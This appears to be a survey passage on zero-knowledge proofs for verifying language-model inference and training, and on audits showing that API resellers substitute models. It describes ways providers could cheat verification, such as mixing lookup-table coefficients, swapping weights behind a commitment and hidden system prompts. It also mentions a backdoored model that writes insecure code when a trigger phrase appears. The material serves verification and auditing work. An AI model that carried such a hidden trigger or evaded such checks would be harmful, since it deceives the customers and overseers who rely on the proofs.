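There is no evidence that anyone exploited the bug, but the cryptography can't rule it out, because a false proof looks exactly like an honest one. Zcash had a separate safeguard, a running count of the money entering and leaving Orchard, which limited the possible damage. A language-model provider could offer something similar by keeping its committed weights so that a trusted auditor can rerun disputed answers. Customers with only the proofs could not tell which were false.

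### Removing checks to save time

Provers have a strong reason to use as few checks as possible. Xue and colleagues analysed circuits from EZKL and ZKML, including transformers, and found that many checks repeat what other equations already guarantee. For instance, two neighbouring operations may both check the range of the number that passes between them. Their tool removed 25.5 per cent of the constraints on average and cut proving time by 33.4 per cent.

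Removing redundant checks by hand is risky. Suppose that x + y = 10 and that separate checks keep x and y between 0 and 10. Either check is redundant, because the equation and the other check imply it. But if a programmer removes both, x = −5 and y = 15 satisfy the equation. Xue and colleagues' tool avoids this by recording which constraints establish each fact. It removes a check only if the remaining constraints guarantee everything the check was meant to.

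The EZKL compiler sends all its range checks through one shared piece of code, whereas ZKML adds them separately wherever it needs them. A mistake in EZKL's shared code could affect the entire model, but reviewers have only one place to check.

### Mixing entries from a lookup table

A check can also be present but too weak. Some provers approximate a curve such as GELU with several short polynomials, each for its own range of inputs, and store the coefficients in a public table. The prover keeps its input secret, so it also has to hide which polynomial it used. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard lookup arguments show that each coefficient is in the table but not that the coefficients come from the same polynomial, so a prover can cheat by mixing coefficients from different polynomials.

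A lookup table might store a curve as two pieces, 6 + 2x for inputs from 0 to 2 and 4 + 3x for inputs from 2 to 4. At x = 1, the right value is 8. A dishonest prover could combine the 6 from the first piece with the 3 from the second and get 9. Both numbers are in the table, so an ordinary lookup accepts them. The prover could also combine the 0 that starts the first range with the 4 that ends the second, and show that its input lies between 0 and 4, a range that no polynomial in the table was meant for.

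ZIP, built by Riasi and colleagues, stores the coefficients in a fixed order and adds equations that force the prover to use a complete set from one polynomial. A second table holds the endpoints of the ranges, and further equations force the prover to choose two neighbouring endpoints, in order, with the input between them. For GELU, the lookup table needs only 70 entries.

Riasi and colleagues describe these attacks as dangers of applying standard methods naively, not as bugs they found in another group's prover. zkLLM doesn't have this weakness in its function tables, because it combines each input and output into a single number before the lookup. ZIP's experiments used models much smaller than the language models discussed here, for tasks such as recognising digits and classifying the sentiment of sentences.

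### Reviews of language-model provers

*Sable* describes a similar gap in its own system, whose proof does not check that the committed weights are in the permitted range. Anyone can check this and compute the commitment themselves if the weights are public, but the provider computes it if they are secret. Out-of-range weights would then invalidate two of the theorems that the system depends on. A range proof for all the weights, made once per model, would close the gap. It would need about 33 billion lookups, less than 5 per cent as many as one proof for a 16,000-token text, but *Sable*'s developers haven't built it. The main proof also reveals some information about the weights, so the current version is better suited to open models.

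Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) records an outside audit of EZKL, with 11 weeks of work in March 2025. Zkonduit, which develops EZKL, says the audited version was 21.0.0. South and colleagues made their nanoGPT proofs in 2024, before the audit. No published audit or soundness bug is known for DeepProve, zkLLM or zkGPT. DeepProve's developers released its circuits, prover and verifier in June 2026, and Lagrange Labs (2026) reports that the system has generated more than 12 million proofs. Those proofs show that the system works for honest users, but they don't show whether it rejects false proofs.

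Automated tools find only some of the bugs. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) tested six tools on real vulnerabilities. Together, the tools detected 32 of 70 bugs when the faulty code was isolated, but only 11 of 56 in complete projects. They found none of the six errors in circuit design. All six tools are for Circom, a language for writing circuits, whereas EZKL and ZKML generate halo2 circuits and many newer provers have their own code. Few existing tools would therefore work on a language-model prover without changes.

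Fiat–Shamir code needs a separate review. The security company Cantina recommends listing every random number the verifier would have chosen and confirming that the hash used to generate it covers everything the prover could have changed beforehand. A *Sable* proof for one 4,000-token text uses about 510,000 such numbers. A program generates them in loops, so reviewers don't have to trace each one, but omitting a value from the hash in one loop could affect thousands of them.

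### What the customer still has to trust

A customer with a valid proof no longer has to trust the provider's server or the program that made the proof. Instead, the customer relies on the following:

| Relied on | What a fault could allow | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and cryptographic assumptions | Forged proofs, even if all the code is correct | A public specification and soundness analysis |
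| Circuit and compiler | Valid proofs of false outputs | Independent compilation, audits, formal verification |
| Verifier program | Acceptance of invalid proofs | Open code and a second verifier |
| Setup | Proofs for the wrong circuit or, with KZG, forged proofs | Recomputing the verification key, a public ceremony with many contributors |
| Commitment to the weights | Weights outside the range that the theorems assume | A range proof for the weights |

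This is still an improvement, because outsiders can inspect these parts once for all customers, while a provider without proofs could cheat on any answer at any time. The benefit depends on the parts being open and on someone inspecting them again when they change.

A second implementation helps most if it shares little with the first. Zcash had two separate programs for checking transactions, zcashd and Zebra, but a bug in the circuit library they shared affected both. Two verifiers for a language-model proof would likewise both accept a false output if it satisfied the same incomplete set of equations. Testers need an independent version of the computation to find errors in the equations. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) presents a tool that runs the same program on many zkVMs and a reference simulator and reports important disagreements. A similar test for language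 models would need an exact public definition of the integer model, including every rounding rule.

Formal verification uses a computer to check a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. It can rule out whole classes of bugs, but only if the specification is right and the verified model matches the code that runs. Kolozyan and colleagues found that no zkVM had been verified end to end. Most projects had verified only the constraints, and one of those had assumed that its lookup argument was sound. In another project, researchers proved that a verifier matched its specification, but nobody had proved that the specification was sound. FlashProve's Lean verifier closes part of this gap.

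Even audited and partly verified software can become unsafe after an update. In June 2026, an AI auditor developed by Axiom forged a proof that the blockchain company StarkWare's unmodified verifiers accepted. Another firm had audited the system, and some of its circuits had been formally verified in Lean, but a later revision of the code introduced the bug. StarkWare's users were not at risk because only an authorised prover could submit proofs. This safeguard wouldn't protect a language-model customer, because the authorised prover would be the provider, whose claims the proof is meant to check.

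When someone finds a bug that lets false proofs pass, the circuit's earlier proofs can no longer be trusted. Correcting Zcash's circuit changed its verification key, and the network had to stop accepting Orchard transactions until the new version was ready. A provider that had published an attested benchmark score would have to prove every answer again with the corrected circuit. It could redo the proofs only if it had kept the weights and test questions, so a contract that relies on attestations should require the provider to keep both.

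## What a valid proof leaves open about a model

If the circuit has every check it needs, the verifier works and nobody has broken the cryptography, a valid proof establishes that the provider knows weights W that match the commitment C and give the output y for the input x. The proof doesn't cover most of what customers want to know about a model, and a provider can mislead them about nearly all of that without failing verification.

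### The name behind the commitment

A commitment fixes a set of weights but doesn't show which model they belong to. If a company announces a new flagship model but commits to the weights of an older, cheaper one, all its proofs will verify, because it always uses the weights it committed to.

If the weights are open, customers can catch this by downloading the model, converting it to integers by the published rules and computing the commitment themselves. This works only if the commitment contains no secret randomness. The random multiple that hides the weights in a Hyrax commitment also makes two commitments to the same weights look unrelated. An open model's weights are already public, so the provider can leave the random multiple out. South and colleagues mention that EZKL can switch off weight privacy and hashing for such models, which also speeds up the proofs.

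When a model's weights are closed, someone who has seen them has to vouch for them. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a trusted registrar. The registrar receives an integer export of the model, recomputes the commitments (eight for each transformer block), and signs the registration only if they match the ones submitted. The signed record also names the original model, but the registrar's word is the only evidence for that name. The proofs don't show that the publisher trained the model as claimed or exported the right weights.

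The company decides which weights a closed model's name refers to, so a commitment is most useful when it links a customer's answers to outsiders' work on the same weights. If a government institute tests a model before release and receives proofs for the test answers, it can publish the commitment in those proofs. Customers can then compare it with the commitment in their own proofs. Without that published commitment, a company could submit one version for testing and commit to another for its customers.

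Commitments could also help with disputes about whether a model has changed. South and colleagues cite concerns that OpenAI's models had become worse over time. If proofs from, say, March and June contain the same commitment, new weights can't explain a decline between those months. If the commitments differ, the weights or their integer encoding changed, but customers still have to find out whether the new version is worse. The company would need to publish its commitments in one place, since otherwise it could give customers different commitments under the same model name.

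### The proved model and the served model

Companies normally measure a model's advertised scores on the floating-point original, while most proofs cover an integer version. A provider that serves the integer version can prove that every answer came from it, but the published scores were measured on a slightly different model.

The difference is usually defended as small, and zkGPT's perplexity figures suggest that it is. These averages support a claim about the model's general quality but not about a particular answer, because a tiny error can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses.

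More precise integers make this rarer. In tests on the first block of a model with 32 million parameters, Xiaolong Liang and colleagues found a relative error of about 1,000 parts per million with 16 binary digits after the point, 60 with 20 digits, and 4 with 24. Each four-digit increase also made the largest intermediate integers eight bits longer. With 20 digits, the error grew to about 140 parts per million over all eight blocks. The tests used a few very short texts, and no level of precision rules out a near tie.

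Another approach is to prove the floating-point calculation itself. Garg, Jain and colleagues (2022) looked for efficient ways to do this. They describe the usual method, which translates each operation into a circuit that works on individual bits and follows IEEE 754, the standard for storing and rounding floating-point numbers. These circuits are large because a floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, so even addition requires shifting one number to match the other's exponent, adding the digits and rounding the result.

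ZIP, the system of Riasi and colleagues, avoids much of this work for activation functions. The server computes the function normally, at 64-bit precision, and passes the result to the next layer. It separately evaluates a polynomial that approximates the function and proves that the two values are close:

|a − b| / |a| ≤ δ,

where a is the normal result, b is the polynomial's value and δ is a fixed bound. The approximation serves only as a check, so it doesn't make the model's output less accurate.

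For GELU at x = 1, the exact value is about 0.84134. Suppose the polynomial gives 0.84130 and the bound δ is one part in 10,000. An honest server passes on 0.84134, which is within the bound, but a dishonest one could pass on any value from about 0.84122 to 0.84138. The proof shows only that the value is in this range. A tighter bound would narrow the range but require a more accurate polynomial.

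ZIP doesn't fully close the gap for language models. They usually run at 16 bits or fewer, so a proof of a 64-bit calculation is also about a different version of the model. The order of additions matters too. In 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 is 1. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that is fast, and a proof of the served computation has to follow that order.

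Riasi and colleagues acknowledge that proving and verifying take longer with ZIP than with integer methods. ZIP needs a few thousand constraints for each activation, up to a thousand times fewer than earlier methods at the same precision. GPT-2 small computes 36,864 activations per token. At 3,000 constraints each, the activations alone would need about 110 million constraints per token, whereas South and colleagues needed 9.4 million for a whole nanoGPT pass. This comparison is rough because the two systems use different kinds of constraints. Still, it helps explain why Riasi and colleagues tested ZIP on tasks such as recognising digits and analysing faces.

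Attestable combines the two approaches, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company's technical post describes the mixture inconsistently. The company writes in one passage that all matrix multiplications use integers, and in another that "almost all of the operations" use floating point. Both statements could be true if the company is counting types of operation, but they conflict if it is counting the amount of arithmetic, because most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication.

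### Models built to be proved

Developers can also change the model to use fewer operations that are hard to prove. Xiaolong Liang and colleagues use the Homomorphic–Nonhomomorphic Decomposition (HND) transformer, which replaces softmax with scaled products of queries and keys, and the activation function with a quadratic polynomial, az² + bz. A few scale factors still require square roots or divisions. Small correction networks compute these outside the proof, and the prover treats the factors as public inputs.

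The proof therefore shows that the normalisation is correct only if the factors are correct. For a row with the numbers 3 and 4, root mean square normalisation multiplies each number by 1/√12.5, or about 0.283, which gives 0.85 and 1.13. If the table of factors contains 0.5 instead, the result is 1.5 and 2. The proof still verifies, because it shows only that the prover multiplied by the factor in the table. Another computer could recompute the factors, but the published experiments don't link such a check to the proofs.

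The largest model Xiaolong Liang and colleagues tested has 124 million parameters and the same width and number of blocks as GPT-2 small. Proving its 12 blocks for an eight-token text took 1,093 seconds, and verification took 2.8 seconds. On one thread and without its main optimisations, zkGPT took 320 seconds to prove GPT-2, including softmax, for what appears to be a 32-token input. The hardware differs, and Liang and colleagues claim no speedup over other systems. For the smaller model, checking a block's proof took more than twice as long as recomputing the block. Their prover also publishes every intermediate number, so the system can't keep a model confidential.

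A redesigned model also has to work as well as the one it replaces. The 32-million-parameter HND model produced infinite or undefined scores on 588 of 42,534 test sequences until the researchers limited some of its correction factors. A company that sells an ordinary transformer would have to train a new model to use this method, then establish the new model's quality from scratch.

### Text the customer doesn't see

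In the statement f(W, x) = y, x is the model's entire input, and the customer usually writes only part of it. Many providers add a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the customer's message. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant which phone to buy, and the provider has added hidden instructions to favour one manufacturer. The proof still verifies, because the advertised weights did produce the recommendation.

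If x contains only the customer's question, the provider can't prove this answer, because the model's input also included the provider's instructions. If x contains the whole input and is public, the customer can read those instructions, which the provider may want to keep secret. The provider could instead make part of x private. But if nothing restricts the private part, the provider could use it to instruct the model to repeat a prepared answer word for word, and the proof would be nearly worthless.

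Publishing a commitment to the system prompt in advance, as with the weights, would prevent this if the circuit allowed no other hidden text. An auditor could read the prompt once in confidence, and customers could check from each proof that it hadn't changed. Retrieved documents are harder to handle because they vary between requests. They need something like zkAgent's separate proofs for tool outputs, which show where a text came from but not whether it is true.

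The basic statement also leaves out filters and routers. When a filter blocks an answer and sends a standard refusal, the refusal doesn't come from the committed weights, so the provider needs a separate proof that the filter made this decision. The filter may also be a language model, with its own weights to commit to. A router chooses which of several models handles a request. If a company advertises that difficult questions go to its largest model, a proof shows which committed model answered, but not whether the router followed that rule.

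The proofs in zkGPT and the HND system start from the input table, so they don't cover the customer's prompt. A provider could use the table for a different question and still produce a valid proof, unless the customer checks that the table matches the prompt.

### Answers that nobody proved

A proof for one answer gives no evidence about the next. South and colleagues argue that proofs for enough varied requests give reasonable assurance that the provider is serving the claimed model. How much assurance they give depends on whose requests the provider must answer with a proof.

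Suppose a provider gives a cheaper model to 5 per cent of its customers and the advertised one to everyone else, and that all customers send equally many requests. If an auditor draws 300 answers at random from all customers, the provider's chance of escaping detection is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 million. If one randomly chosen customer makes all 300 challenges, the provider escapes 95 per cent of the time, because the answers are evidence almost entirely about that customer's own service. A provider could exploit this by reserving the advertised model for large business accounts, which are the most likely to demand proofs.

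Customers can pool their proofs and confirm that they all contain the same commitment. But checking a proof normally requires the prompt and the answer, which customers with confidential requests may be unwilling to share. A proof system that keeps prompts and answers private would help, as long as each customer can confirm which request a proof belongs to.

### What a proved score is worth

An attested score is exact for the questions in the test, but customers use it to predict how the model will do on other questions. HumanEval has only 164 problems. If a model solves 70 per cent of such problems in general, its score on a random set of 164 has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. A proof does not reduce this uncertainty.

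A provider can also choose which version of a model to publish a proof for. Suppose it trains 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 70 per cent, and publishes a proof only for the one with the highest score. If their results are independent, that score will be about 77 per cent on average. Versions of the same model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but the attestation wouldn't show how many versions the provider had tried.

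Training on the test itself inflates the score much more. If the provider proves the score of a model trained this way but serves a different one, customers can detect the switch only by comparing the commitment in the score's proof with those in the proofs for their answers. If the provider serves the same model it tested, the commitments match, and only testing the model on new questions can show that the score was misleading.

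A company could truthfully prove that training improved a model on one measure without disclosing that it made the model worse on another. Junkai Liang and colleagues, who developed zkLLMPoT, cite results in which additional training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token rose from about 27 to 37 per cent. The training also raised the model's loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63, which lowered that probability from about 30 to 20 per cent.

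South and colleagues suggest that when someone raises a new concern, such as bias against a particular group, the provider could prove results on an additional test set. Civil liberties organisations might ask for such audits. Every new question would need a new proof from the provider, and someone would have to pay for each proof.

### Safety, fairness and training history

A proof of inference shows that the provider ran the model correctly, but it does not show that the model is safe. Suppose someone has trained a hidden trigger into the weights, so that the model writes secure code unless the request contains a certain phrase. The insecure code it writes in response to that phrase is still a correct output of the committed weights, so its proof verifies. Similarly, if a model rates otherwise identical job applications differently depending on the applicant's name, each rating can have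 a valid proof. A proof of inference also does not show whether the developer had permission to use the training data.

zkLLMPoT gets closer to these questions, because the auditor chooses what to measure. Despite its full title, which calls it a proof of training, it doesn't prove any training steps, only the finished model's loss. If the developer has also committed to an earlier version, it can show an improvement over that version. Junkai Liang and colleagues warn that the certificate isn't a general guarantee of safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use.

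Proving the training itself requires much more work. Each training step has a forward pass, a backward pass that computes how each weight affects the loss, and an update to the weights. zkPoT, an early system, proved the training of a logistic regression with about 1,000 parameters. Kaizen and ZKAudit later proved training steps for image classifiers.

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026) extended this to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. It proves fine-tuning by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, so that the model uses W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, A and B have 65,536 entries in total, compared with almost 17 million in W. The prover therefore updates far fewer weights, but it still has to run the whole model forwards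 and backwards.

| System | What one proof covers | Parameters | Proving | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training a logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 s | 30 s |
| Kaizen | One training step of an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit | One training step of an image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 s | 1.9–3.7 s |
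| zkLLMPoT | Loss on 512 tokens, no training | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41–131 s, estimated | Under 0.5 s |

Liao and colleagues describe VeriLoRA as about a thousand times slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but by their figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, it is 137 times slower, taking 122 seconds instead of 0.89. The VeriLoRA times exclude commitments, which take another 156 to 554 seconds. Including them makes VeriLoRA about 310 times slower for this model.

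Liao and colleagues proved only single fine-tuning steps, but a full run has many. At 249 seconds each, proving 10,000 one-example steps for the largest model would take about 29 days, and each proof would have to start from the weights that the previous step produced. A complete chain of proofs would show that the developer followed the stated procedure on the committed data. It would be good evidence of where the fine-tuned weights came from, but someone would still have to examine the data and test the resulting model.

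### The dispute over training runs

Governments also have reason to check training, because some rules depend on how much computation a developer used. The EU AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, and regulators rely on developers to report their own totals. Any international agreement to limit training would face the same problem, with more at stake.

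Policy researchers have called zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical for the largest models. Yonadav Shavit wrote in 2023 that such methods can't efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of parameters. Mauricio Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proofs would multiply the computation for training by about 500,000 and would reveal the model's architecture. At that rate, verifying a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion.

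In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang accepted these assessments of existing systems but blamed the systems' method, which is to convert the model to integers and try to prove a whole pass or training step at once. They consider the conversion acceptable for inference but not for training, because the aim there is to show that particular processors carried out a particular sequence of operations.

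The proposed alternative relies on spot checks. The developer commits to the architecture, training data and initial weights before training starts. During training, it publishes hashes of six intermediate tables per layer at every step, while devices on the network record hashes of the data that passes between computers. An auditor then picks a step, a table and some random entries. The developer reruns that step and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed data under the floating-point rules of the actual hardware. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, but the developer needs them only for the chosen entries.

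If the auditor checks 4,605 random entries, an error that affects 1 per cent of a table escapes about once in 10²⁰ checks. An error in 0.1 per cent of the entries escapes about 1 per cent of the time, and a single false entry in a table of a million almost always does. The auditor also has to pick the right step. If a developer cheats in one step out of a million and the auditor checks 1,000 at random, the chance of finding that step is 0.1 per cent. Checking random steps may be enough to verify a limit on total computation, since a large violation would have to affect many steps, but it protects much less well against a few altered steps that plant a hidden trigger.

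Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly because the processors would have to do every calculation in a fixed order. They expect a deployable prototype in about three years, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They have not built or measured the complete system, and they list 13 open problems. The initial design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, so it would need extensions to cover many leading models.

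They consider a proof of the backward pass the riskiest of these problems, and write that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with at least a million parameters. This is hard to reconcile with their own description of VeriLoRA as proving the backward pass for a 13-billion-parameter model. They may mean a proof that uses the hardware's own floating-point arithmetic, which VeriLoRA doesn't use.

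Their reply offers regulators evidence based on random samples and on network devices they would have to trust, so it doesn't refute the judgement that proving every operation of a large training run is impractical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the limit of existing systems for proving inference at about 13 billion parameters, but FlashProve has since produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion. No comparable result exists for training. Even if one arrives, a proof that a company stayed below a limit in one run wouldn't rule out a second run on unmonitored computers.

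## Evidence from deployed services, and other ways to check them

Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether companies that sell access to language models serve the models they name. They tested endpoints, the web addresses where a company offers a particular model. A quarter to nearly half of the endpoints behaved differently from the reference model, but the tests seldom showed why.

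### How often endpoints differ

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could compare each endpoint's text with text they had generated themselves. In the main test, the endpoint and the reference model continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles about ten times each. The researchers then counted the positions at which two continuations of the same fragment had the same character. The distance between endpoint and reference is

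D = a + b − 2c,

where a is the average number of matches between two reference texts, b is the average between two endpoint texts, and c is the average between one text of each kind. If all three averages are 100, D is 0. If c is only 90, D is 20. Some distance also arises by chance, so the test estimates how large D gets when both sets of texts come from the same model.

Eleven endpoints (35 per cent) differed from Meta's released weights at both precisions that Gao and colleagues accepted as faithful. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and in one case the distance from the reference was about as large as that between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues state that none of the companies saw the research before publication.

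Later audits looked at resellers, which pass requests on to other companies' models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that sell models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't. They found 17 such services, used in 187 research papers, and in late 2025 tested eight models at each of three services, or 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions, matched 11 of the endpoints to a model other than the one advertised.

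*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's identity with questions about obscure numerical facts. Near the limits of its knowledge, a model often gives the same answer every time, even if it is wrong, and other models are less likely to give that answer. Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted its recorded answers on 4.3 per cent of 681 such questions, while an endpoint sold under that name contradicted them on 47.9 per cent.

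| Audit | Endpoints tested | Differed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31, at nine hosts of Llama models | 11 (35 per cent) | Published weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24, at three unofficial resellers | 11 (46 per cent) | Developers' own services |
| Fang and colleagues | 28, at six resellers | 7 (25 per cent) | Endpoints assumed to be genuine |

Chance can't explain these totals, because 28 honest endpoints would produce only one or two false alarms on average at the 5 per cent significance level that Fang and colleagues used. But none of the audits used a random sample of the market, so the percentages don't estimate how common substitution is. The two reseller audits also used an official or other trusted endpoint as the reference, so they didn't test whether developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic serve their own models faithfully.

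*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a classifier recognised answers as coming from the advertised model. For GPT-5, the share was 97 per cent on the official service, but below half at three of the nine gateways that offered the model, and 13 per cent at one of those three. The paper also checked bills for GPT-4o and found that two of ten gateways charged more than their published prices implied, one of them by 63 per cent. A proof that the right model had answered would not have revealed the overcharging.

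### What a difference can mean

A company that hosts an open model may quantise it, add a hidden watermark to its text, or make a mistake in the code that draws tokens. Gao and colleagues list these as possible causes. Perplexity's text was less varied than the reference text, and a lower temperature setting would also have that effect.

Small differences between hosts are normal, so detecting one does not prove fraud. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present IRIS, a test that asks a model for random numbers or strings and looks for patterns in its answers. They compared pairs of companies that offered the same open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 cases. They attribute this to quantisation and to differences in the low-level software that does the calculations.

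Quantisation can't explain differences at a reseller of a closed model, because the reseller doesn't have the weights. But the reseller can still add instructions to the prompt, cut long conversations short or reduce the model's hidden reasoning. Fang and colleagues measured how such changes affect several identity tests. They put role instructions before the questions, raised the temperature or added retrieved documents, without changing the model. In 30 trials with honest endpoints, the test of Gao and colleagues raised 29 false alarms, LLMmap raised 19, IRIS raised 6, and their own method raised none. The term "false alarm" is a little unfair to Gao's test, which checks whether the text has changed, because a new prompt does change the text. But the result for LLMmap means some of the 11 mismatches at unofficial resellers may have come from altered prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured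 a false-alarm rate of only 3 per cent for LLMmap, on endpoints they had set up themselves.

Their individual results also aren't all consistent with a reseller saving money by using a cheaper model. In six of the 11 cases, the match was a much smaller model or a version that skips the reasoning step. In four, it was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini. In the remaining case, it was a specific version of the advertised DeepSeek model.

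Two resellers offered endpoints labelled GPT-5 that LLMmap identified as GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. These endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, while Qwen2.5-7B, a similarly sized open model, solved just 3 per cent of the same problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the original on standard tests, but it seems more likely that LLMmap misidentified the model, or that the resellers sent only some requests to a small one.

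Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers but answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off its reasoning. If so, the answers came from the right weights, and a zk-SNARK that covered only the weights, input and output would have passed verification.

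The best evidence of deliberate substitution is a price comparison by Fang and colleagues. Seven resellers offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version differed from the reference at five resellers, while the more expensive one differed at only one. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy across 24 endpoints, but that sample is small and covers many different models.

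### Testing outputs regularly

Statistical tests are cheap enough to repeat every day. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model chooses from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so 250 requests, costing 0.3 to 4.8 cents in total, are usually enough to reveal that a provider has completely replaced the claimed model with another. The provider doesn't have to cooperate or know about the test, and its weights stay secret.

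These tests are much weaker when the provider swaps the model for only some answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed text from a large Llama model with text from its 8-bit version. When a fifth of the texts came from the 8-bit version, Gao's test did no better than chance. IRIS detected 30 per cent substitution about 85 per cent of the time, but only after leaving out a fifth of the model pairs because they were too hard to tell apart. With proofs, about 300 random challenges are usually enough to catch a provider that falsifies 1 per cent of its answers.

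Even complete replacement by a quantised version can go unnoticed. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original models from their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks don't help much either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8 per cent.

A provider may also recognise the test, since few ordinary customers ask for a random colour 50 times. Fang and colleagues make the test harder to recognise by generating new questions and rewording them as ordinary requests. Requesting proofs of randomly chosen answers avoids the problem if the provider commits to its answers before it learns which ones were chosen.

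### Running the answer again

Someone who has the weights can rerun the model on the same text, which is a far more sensitive check than looking for statistical patterns. But outputs differ between computers even when a service runs the model it claims to run. Cai and colleagues set two open models to always choose the highest-scoring token and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services. No service's output exactly matched what the same model produced on their own machine. Rounding differences between machines can change one token, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

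The checker can keep such differences from building up by running the provider's finished answer through the model and comparing the intermediate numbers at each position. According to *VeriLLM*, this takes about 1 per cent as much computation as generating the answer. The checker must allow a margin for rounding, so it will miss any change the provider makes that is small enough to fit within that margin.

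In VeriLLM's network, the computer that generates an answer publishes hashes of its intermediate results. Several other computers then recheck the work. One honest checker is enough to expose a wrong answer, because it can use the hashes to prove a mismatch. A zero-knowledge proof is needed only if the dispute continues. Most answers are correct, so a lazy checker could approve everything and nearly always be right. To prevent this, the network asks checkers for randomly chosen numbers from their own calculations and takes away the deposit of any checker that can't supply them.

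When the model draws tokens at random, *DiFR* fixes the seed of the random number generator in advance, so the checker can predict nearly every token. A statistical test, by contrast, accepts any answer the model might plausibly have given.

In all these methods, the checker needs the model's weights. In VeriLLM, each computer may hold only some of the model's layers, but the participants together have all of them. A company with a closed model would have to give the weights to an auditor it trusted, and customers would have to trust that auditor too.

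### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't normally read or change. The processor then signs a report containing a hash of the program and its data, including the model's weights. A customer who checks the signature knows what ran without seeing the weights, provided the manufacturer's hardware works as promised.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, about 3 per cent. With one request at a time, the loss was 15 per cent. The model runs in its usual floating-point arithmetic, so nobody has to convert it to integers. The report can also cover the whole serving program, including the system prompt and the code that samples tokens, which a basic proof of inference leaves out. Someone still has to read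 that program and confirm that it does what the provider says.

*Attestable Audits*, a paper unrelated to the company Attestable, applies the method to benchmarks. The developer's weights and the auditor's questions go into the protected area, and only the signed result comes out. Unlike with a zk-SNARK for a private model, the developer never sees the questions, so the auditor can reuse them.

The weak point is physical access to the server, which researchers have used in published attacks to extract secrets from the protected area, including the keys that sign the reports. With such a key, a provider could sign a report for a model it never ran. This is a serious limitation when the provider owns the servers, because the company whose claims are being checked then employs the people best placed to attack the hardware. The hardware gives better protection when an independent cloud company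 runs the servers and has no reason to help the provider cheat.

### Test tokens in an encrypted prompt

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that let a server run a model on a prompt it can't read. The customer inserts three test tokens at random positions and changes the attention mask so that these tokens and the real prompt don't affect each other. The server returns the model's scores for every position. The customer compares the scores at the test tokens with a precomputed list from the correct model, and the server can't tell which positions are being checked.

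The three tokens can be placed in a 100-token prompt in 176,851 ways, so a server has little chance of guessing their positions and running the real model only there. Using a different model for the whole prompt also fails. When Pal and colleagues reran the same model in different batch sizes, the scores differed by at most 10.9 in total. A single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471, and 8-bit quantisation by at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues suggest accepting differences of up to 15 or 20. But these measurements come from ordinary runs, and private inference usually involves further approximations, so a working system may need a wider margin.

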